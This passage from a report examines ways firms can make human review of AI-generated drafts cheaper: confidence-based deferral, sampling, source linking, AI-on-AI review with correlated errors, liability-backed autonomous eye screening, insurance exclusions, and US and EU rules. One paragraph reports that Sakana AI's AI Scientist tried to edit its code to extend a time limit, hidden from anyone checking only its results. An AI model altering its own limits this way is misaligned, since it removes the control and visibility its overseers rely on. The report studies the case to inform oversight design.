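where p is the AI's failure rate, a is how much one failure teaches and g is how much skill fades with each case left to the AI. Suppose one failure teaches ten times as much as one neglected case erodes. If the AI fails 10% of the time, the worker must actively handle half of all cases. If it fails 1% of the time, the share rises to 91%, which would cancel most of the time saved by using AI.

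The result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. If people learn half as much from carefully checking a correct answer as from finding a failure, the required share rises from about 15% at a 10% failure rate to 17% at a 1% failure rate, an increase so small that it hardly matters. How much people learn from checking correct work is therefore worth measuring, ideally with junior staff.

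Planted errors could help even if people learn only from failures. Planting them in 5% of drafts from an AI that fails 1% of the time would lower the required share from 91% to about 63%, if people learn as much from a planted error as from a real one.

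## Ways of making review cheaper

Planted errors can keep a reviewer alert, but someone still has to check every draft. A firm can reduce that work in five main ways. It can let the AI decide cases where its confidence is high, check only a random sample of drafts, make each draft quicker to check, use a second AI as the reviewer, or drop the review and have the AI's developer or an insurer pay for mistakes.

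This section compares the methods using a hypothetical firm that receives 1,000 AI drafts, 50 of which contain an error. A professional takes ten minutes to review a draft and catches 80% of the errors. Reviewing every draft therefore takes 10,000 minutes and leaves ten errors undetected.

### Letting the AI decide the cases it is sure of

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out a method for choosing which cases to send to people. For each yes-or-no question, the AI gives a probability x that the answer is yes. The probabilities must be calibrated, which means that about 80% of the cases given a probability of 80% really are a yes. An AI that decides alone picks the likelier answer, so it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The researchers then measure V(x), the share of cases that people get right when they are told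 x. A case should go to a person only if

V(x) > max(x, 1 − x).

V(x) already includes the effects of people ignoring the AI, trusting it too much or putting in less effort, so nobody has to model these separately. But the method assumes that V(x) stays the same when the rule for choosing cases changes.

To measure V(x), the researchers had 1,501 members of the public judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's probability that each one was true and could search the web. When that probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time. They were more accurate than the AI only when its probability was between 33% and 69%. Outside that range they overruled it too often, mainly because they trusted what they had found themselves too much.

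A second group of participants then tried several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Correct answers | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 0 |
| People without AI | 68.9% | 48 |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 |
| AI decides when confident, people see its probability for the rest | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI decides when confident, people judge the rest without its help | 74.7% | 16 |

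Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about cut human time by 55% and improved accuracy, compared with having people decide every case with AI help. The results were close to what the method had predicted. But the AI alone was nearly as accurate as the best arrangement, so each extra correct answer took about 21 minutes of human work.

People improve accuracy less when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, only 13.9% of statements should go to people. Accuracy would then be 86.7%, compared with 86.4% for the AI alone and 83.0% if people decided every statement with Sol's help. These figures assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

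The participants were not professionals, and the experiment counted both kinds of mistake equally. A clinic would send more cases to doctors if missing a disease did more harm than a false alarm. But professionals can also make poor use of a good AI. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists in which an AI outperformed about three-quarters of them, but access to it did not improve their average performance.

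Suppose the invented firm uses the same method, and its AI reports at least 99% confidence in 700 drafts, which then skip review. That saves 7,000 minutes, or 70% of the review work. The number of extra errors depends on how often the AI is right about those 700 drafts. The table keeps the total at 50 errors, and its last column gives the extra loss per escaped error above which full review is better.

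| True accuracy on the 700 drafts | Errors in the 700 | Errors that escape in total | More than under full review | Break-even loss per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7 | 15.6 | 5.6 | 1,250 minutes |
| 97% | 21 | 26.8 | 16.8 | 417 minutes |
| 95% | 35 | 38 | 28 | 250 minutes |

In the last row, the drafts that skip review are as likely to be wrong as any others, so the AI's confidence doesn't help the firm choose which drafts to review. Ahuja found something close to this on summaries of real fund filings. The firm would save the same 7,000 minutes in every row, so it could not detect the problem from its time records.

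Agarwal and colleagues could calibrate their AI because they had almost 42,000 statements with known answers. A law firm or clinic starting to use a tool usually has no comparable data, so it also has to check some of the drafts the AI is confident about. By the rule of three, it needs to check about 300 of these and find no errors to show that the true error rate is below 1%.

### Checking a random sample

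Measuring quality by random sampling takes little reviewer time, but it catches few individual errors. If the firm reviews 100 of its 1,000 drafts, it spends 1,000 minutes and finds about four of the 50 errors, while the other 46 or so reach clients.

When a firm estimates its error rate from a sample of drafts, the accuracy depends on how many drafts it checks, not on their share of the total. If a careful reviewer checks 500 drafts and finds ten errors, the true error rate is probably between 1% and 3.6%, whether the firm sends out 5,000 drafts a year or 500,000. Those 500 checks are 10% of the work of full review at the smaller volume and 0.1% at the larger, so sampling is most attractive for large volumes of similar work.

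Even with 500 checks a year, a firm might need months to notice that an update to the AI had doubled its error rate. At an error rate of 2%, the 42 or so pieces of work checked each month would contain 0.8 errors on average. Doubling the rate would raise that average to only 1.7.

Rare errors also make it hard to measure how well a reviewer catches them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example in which 20 of 1,000 outputs are defective. A random sample of 100 contains about two defective ones, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

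Medicine has used sampled review for decades. US federal rules require laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the cervical smears their staff have read as normal. The sample must include some smears chosen at random and some from women at higher risk, and the laboratory must recheck them before reporting their results. If 10,000 smears read as normal included 50 missed abnormalities, a purely random 10% sample would contain about five of them. Choosing more smears from high-risk women should find more, but the recheck doesn't protect most women whose smears are outside the sample.

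Sampling works better when an AI repeats the same mistake. If one sampled letter uses last year's interest rate, the firm can search for every other letter with that rate and correct them all. It can't search this way for a wrong judgement that depends on the details of one client's case, and it can't correct a mistake in a medicine that a patient has already taken.

### Testing rules and linking claims to sources

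Software can cheaply check anything someone can write as a clear rule, such as a maximum dose. Automatic citation checks work this way. But software can find only the problems its rules cover, which is why Seattle's permit software missed many of those staff had recorded.

A person has to check the rest, and can do it faster if each claim appears beside its source. MIT researchers tested this with SymGen, a system that makes a language model link the facts in its text to cells in a data table. A reader can point at a number and see where it came from. In their user study, people verified the text about 20% faster. A gain of that size would save the invented firm 2,000 minutes, and no more errors would escape as long as reviewers stayed equally careful.

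Giving reviewers a source to check against seems safer than giving them an AI's explanation. Si and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), had 80 online workers check factual claims using either passages from Wikipedia or explanations from ChatGPT. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the group with explanations was faster. But when an explanation was wrong, people tended to believe it.

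Links to sources don't reveal omissions. If an AI summary leaves out a patient's allergy, there is no sentence to link to the record. Software can instead mark what the summary may have left out. In the experiment by Bedi and colleagues, this substantially raised the share of important omissions that reviewers or the software caught. Reviewers also sometimes have to read beyond the linked passage, because the next paragraph can change the meaning of an accurate quotation.

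AI agents are also hard to review because they carry out many steps on their own, and the final result may not show what those steps were. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of the AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit during testing, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who checked only the final results would not have known. Passi and Singh recommend that developers help users connect a result to the steps behind it, but show only the useful steps, because a complete log could take longer to read than the result.

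### Using a second AI as the reviewer

An AI reviewer costs very little per draft, but it may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the draft. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tend to make the same mistakes. The overlap is greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so choosing the two best models doesn't guarantee an independent check.

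Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80% of ordinary errors but none that come from a blind spot it shares with the writer. The table shows how many of the firm's 50 errors would remain after one, two or three such reviewers.

| AI reviewers | No shared errors | 5 shared errors | 20 shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 14 | 26 |
| Two | 2 | 6.8 | 21.2 |
| Three | 0.4 | 5.4 | 20.2 |

If the models' errors are independent, each extra reviewer removes four-fifths of the errors that remain. If the models all miss the same 20 errors per 1,000 drafts, the second and third reviewers add little, and no number of them can bring the total below 20. A firm that assumed independence after seeing three approvals would expect 0.4 errors per 1,000 drafts and get about 50 times as many. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence for this reason, though their paper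 is theoretical.

There is some evidence that different kinds of AI make many of the same errors when grading work, so using one to check another may help little. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised "decision models" as graders of work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they had more time to reason. Passing cases from one kind of grader to the other brought only small gains. The true overlap could be smaller, because some of these apparent errors may be cases on which the human graders disagreed.

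An AI reviewer can still be worth using. With 20 shared errors, one reviewer catches 24 of the firm's 50. Suppose it also wrongly flags 5% of the good drafts, or about 48. A professional who spends ten minutes on each flagged draft needs 720 minutes, or 30 minutes per error found, compared with 250 for full human review. The AI reviewer is therefore a good first filter, but 26 errors remain in the drafts it approves. If an error could be serious, a human check of those drafts could easily be worth paying for too.

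Giving an AI reviewer different information could help more than making it more capable. An AI given both a lawyer's draft and the court decisions it quotes can find a misquotation that another model would miss if given only the draft. According to Wharton Human AI Research, Moehring's work suggests that a slightly weaker AI can also sometimes be more useful to a person working with it, if its information is independent of what the person already sees.

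### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

The remaining option is to stop reviewing individual cases and make someone other than the professional pay for mistakes. A developer that pays for its system's errors has a reason to reduce them and can include the expected cost in its price. The best-established medical example is a test for diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye. The disease can cause blindness, which early treatment often prevents.

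In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first AI system allowed to diagnose diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software advises either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the system, tested it with colleagues on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. It correctly identified 87% of those with more than mild disease and 91% of those without it, compared with the assessments of a specialist centre that used more detailed images. It could analyse the photographs of 96% of patients.

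Suppose a clinic gets a result for 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. At those rates, the system finds 87 of them and misses 13. It also refers about 84 healthy patients. A specialist sees the 171 people referred, and the other 829 go home without anyone reading their images. Some of the 13 missed would be found at the next annual test, but others might lose their sight before then or never return.

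An AI eye test that misses 13% of cases can find more disease than a more accurate test that most patients never have, so a fair comparison must include people who would otherwise go untested. In a randomised trial at Johns Hopkins with 164 young people who had diabetes, everyone offered the AI test at their usual clinic completed an eye examination. Within six months, only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor had completed one.

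The developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said that it carries malpractice insurance and takes responsibility for the system's diagnostic errors. The clinic is still responsible for using the system properly and following up on the result. The American Medical Association also has a policy that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for wrong diagnoses.

Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid roughly $45 per examination in 2022. Whether that can cover liability depends on how many patients whose disease was missed make a claim. If one missed case in 100 led to a claim of $300,000, the 13 misses in 1,000 examinations would cost $39,000 on average, or $39 per examination. If one in 1,000 did, the cost would be $3.90 per examination. The arrangement is affordable mainly if few patients claim. They might not claim because missing the disease for a year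 rarely does harm, or because injured patients don't realise what happened.

Use has been low. Kevin Wu and colleagues found 15,097 US insurance claims for AI tests of this kind between 2018 and mid-2023, while about 38 million Americans have diabetes. Use has probably grown since. Cost may be one obstacle, especially for small clinics. If a camera costs $15,000 and the clinic keeps $20 from each examination after paying for software and staff, the clinic needs 750 examinations to recover the camera's price.

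### What insurers offered in 2026

A firm that drops review could try to insure against the errors instead, but insurers became less willing to cover AI during 2026. In January, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers were preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

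Many other policies don't mention AI at all. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard, where this omission could lead to disputed claims. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) also expects disputes over the wording of new AI exclusions.

In 2025 the company Armilla began offering specialist insurance, through the Lloyd's of London market, that pays out when an AI tool performs much worse than expected. This does not cover every mistake. If a tool is right 95% of the time in tests and stays at 95%, its performance has not declined, and the user may still have to pay for mistakes in the other 5% of cases.

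Insurers also have little experience to base a price on. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI rarely appear. A low number of claims could mean that the risk is small, or that most errors have not yet led to a lawsuit.

A firm that drops review without insurance cover risks having to pay claims itself. At $150 an hour, skipping a ten-minute check on 10,000 drafts a year saves $250,000, so one uninsured claim for $1 million would cancel four years of savings. Passi and Singh warn that users of AI agents can become "liability sponges", who take the blame for failures they had no real power to prevent. Professionals whose policies exclude AI are particularly exposed, because they could lose their licence as well as having to pay the claim.

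### Where the law limits the savings

Professional rules prevent structural engineers from using several of these methods. American engineers must direct the designs they seal, and German checking engineers must review the calculations in full, so neither can rely on a random sample or on the developer's promise to pay. Software can speed up these reviews, but engineers can't skip the designs for which the AI reports the highest confidence.

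US rules on medical software encourage developers to keep a clinician involved. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a medical device and so avoids FDA regulation. One condition, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. The exemption depends on what the software is designed to allow, so it doesn't guarantee that a busy doctor will carry out the review.

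The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the law. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) records that the FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January. The FDA has relaxed one point, and according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it won't enforce its device requirements against certain software merely because the software gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that software for urgent decisions may still fail the test, since the clinician may have no time to review its reasoning. The guidance doesn't cover software that advises patients directly.

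A developer that wants to remove the clinician's check will therefore often need FDA authorisation, as the eye-screening company did. Authorisation has a large upfront cost but removes the cost of reviewing each case. This makes sense for a test that millions of people need, but much less sense for a tool with a few thousand users.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical ones. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice faults, overrule them and stop them. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk. The article requires people to confirm each result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where it generally requires two people. For other systems, reviewing a sample of results or automating some cases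 could therefore be lawful, though national law or professional rules may still require a check of every case.

The duty has not taken effect yet. In July 2026, the European Union adopted a regulation postponing it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duty was delayed partly because technical standards are late, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

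Systems already on the market when the rules start will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The European Union also told the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product law protects people well enough to replace parts of the Act. The Commission may limit the oversight duty, among other parts, so a hospital planning to let AI clear scans in 2028 doesn't yet know exactly what the Act will require of its software.
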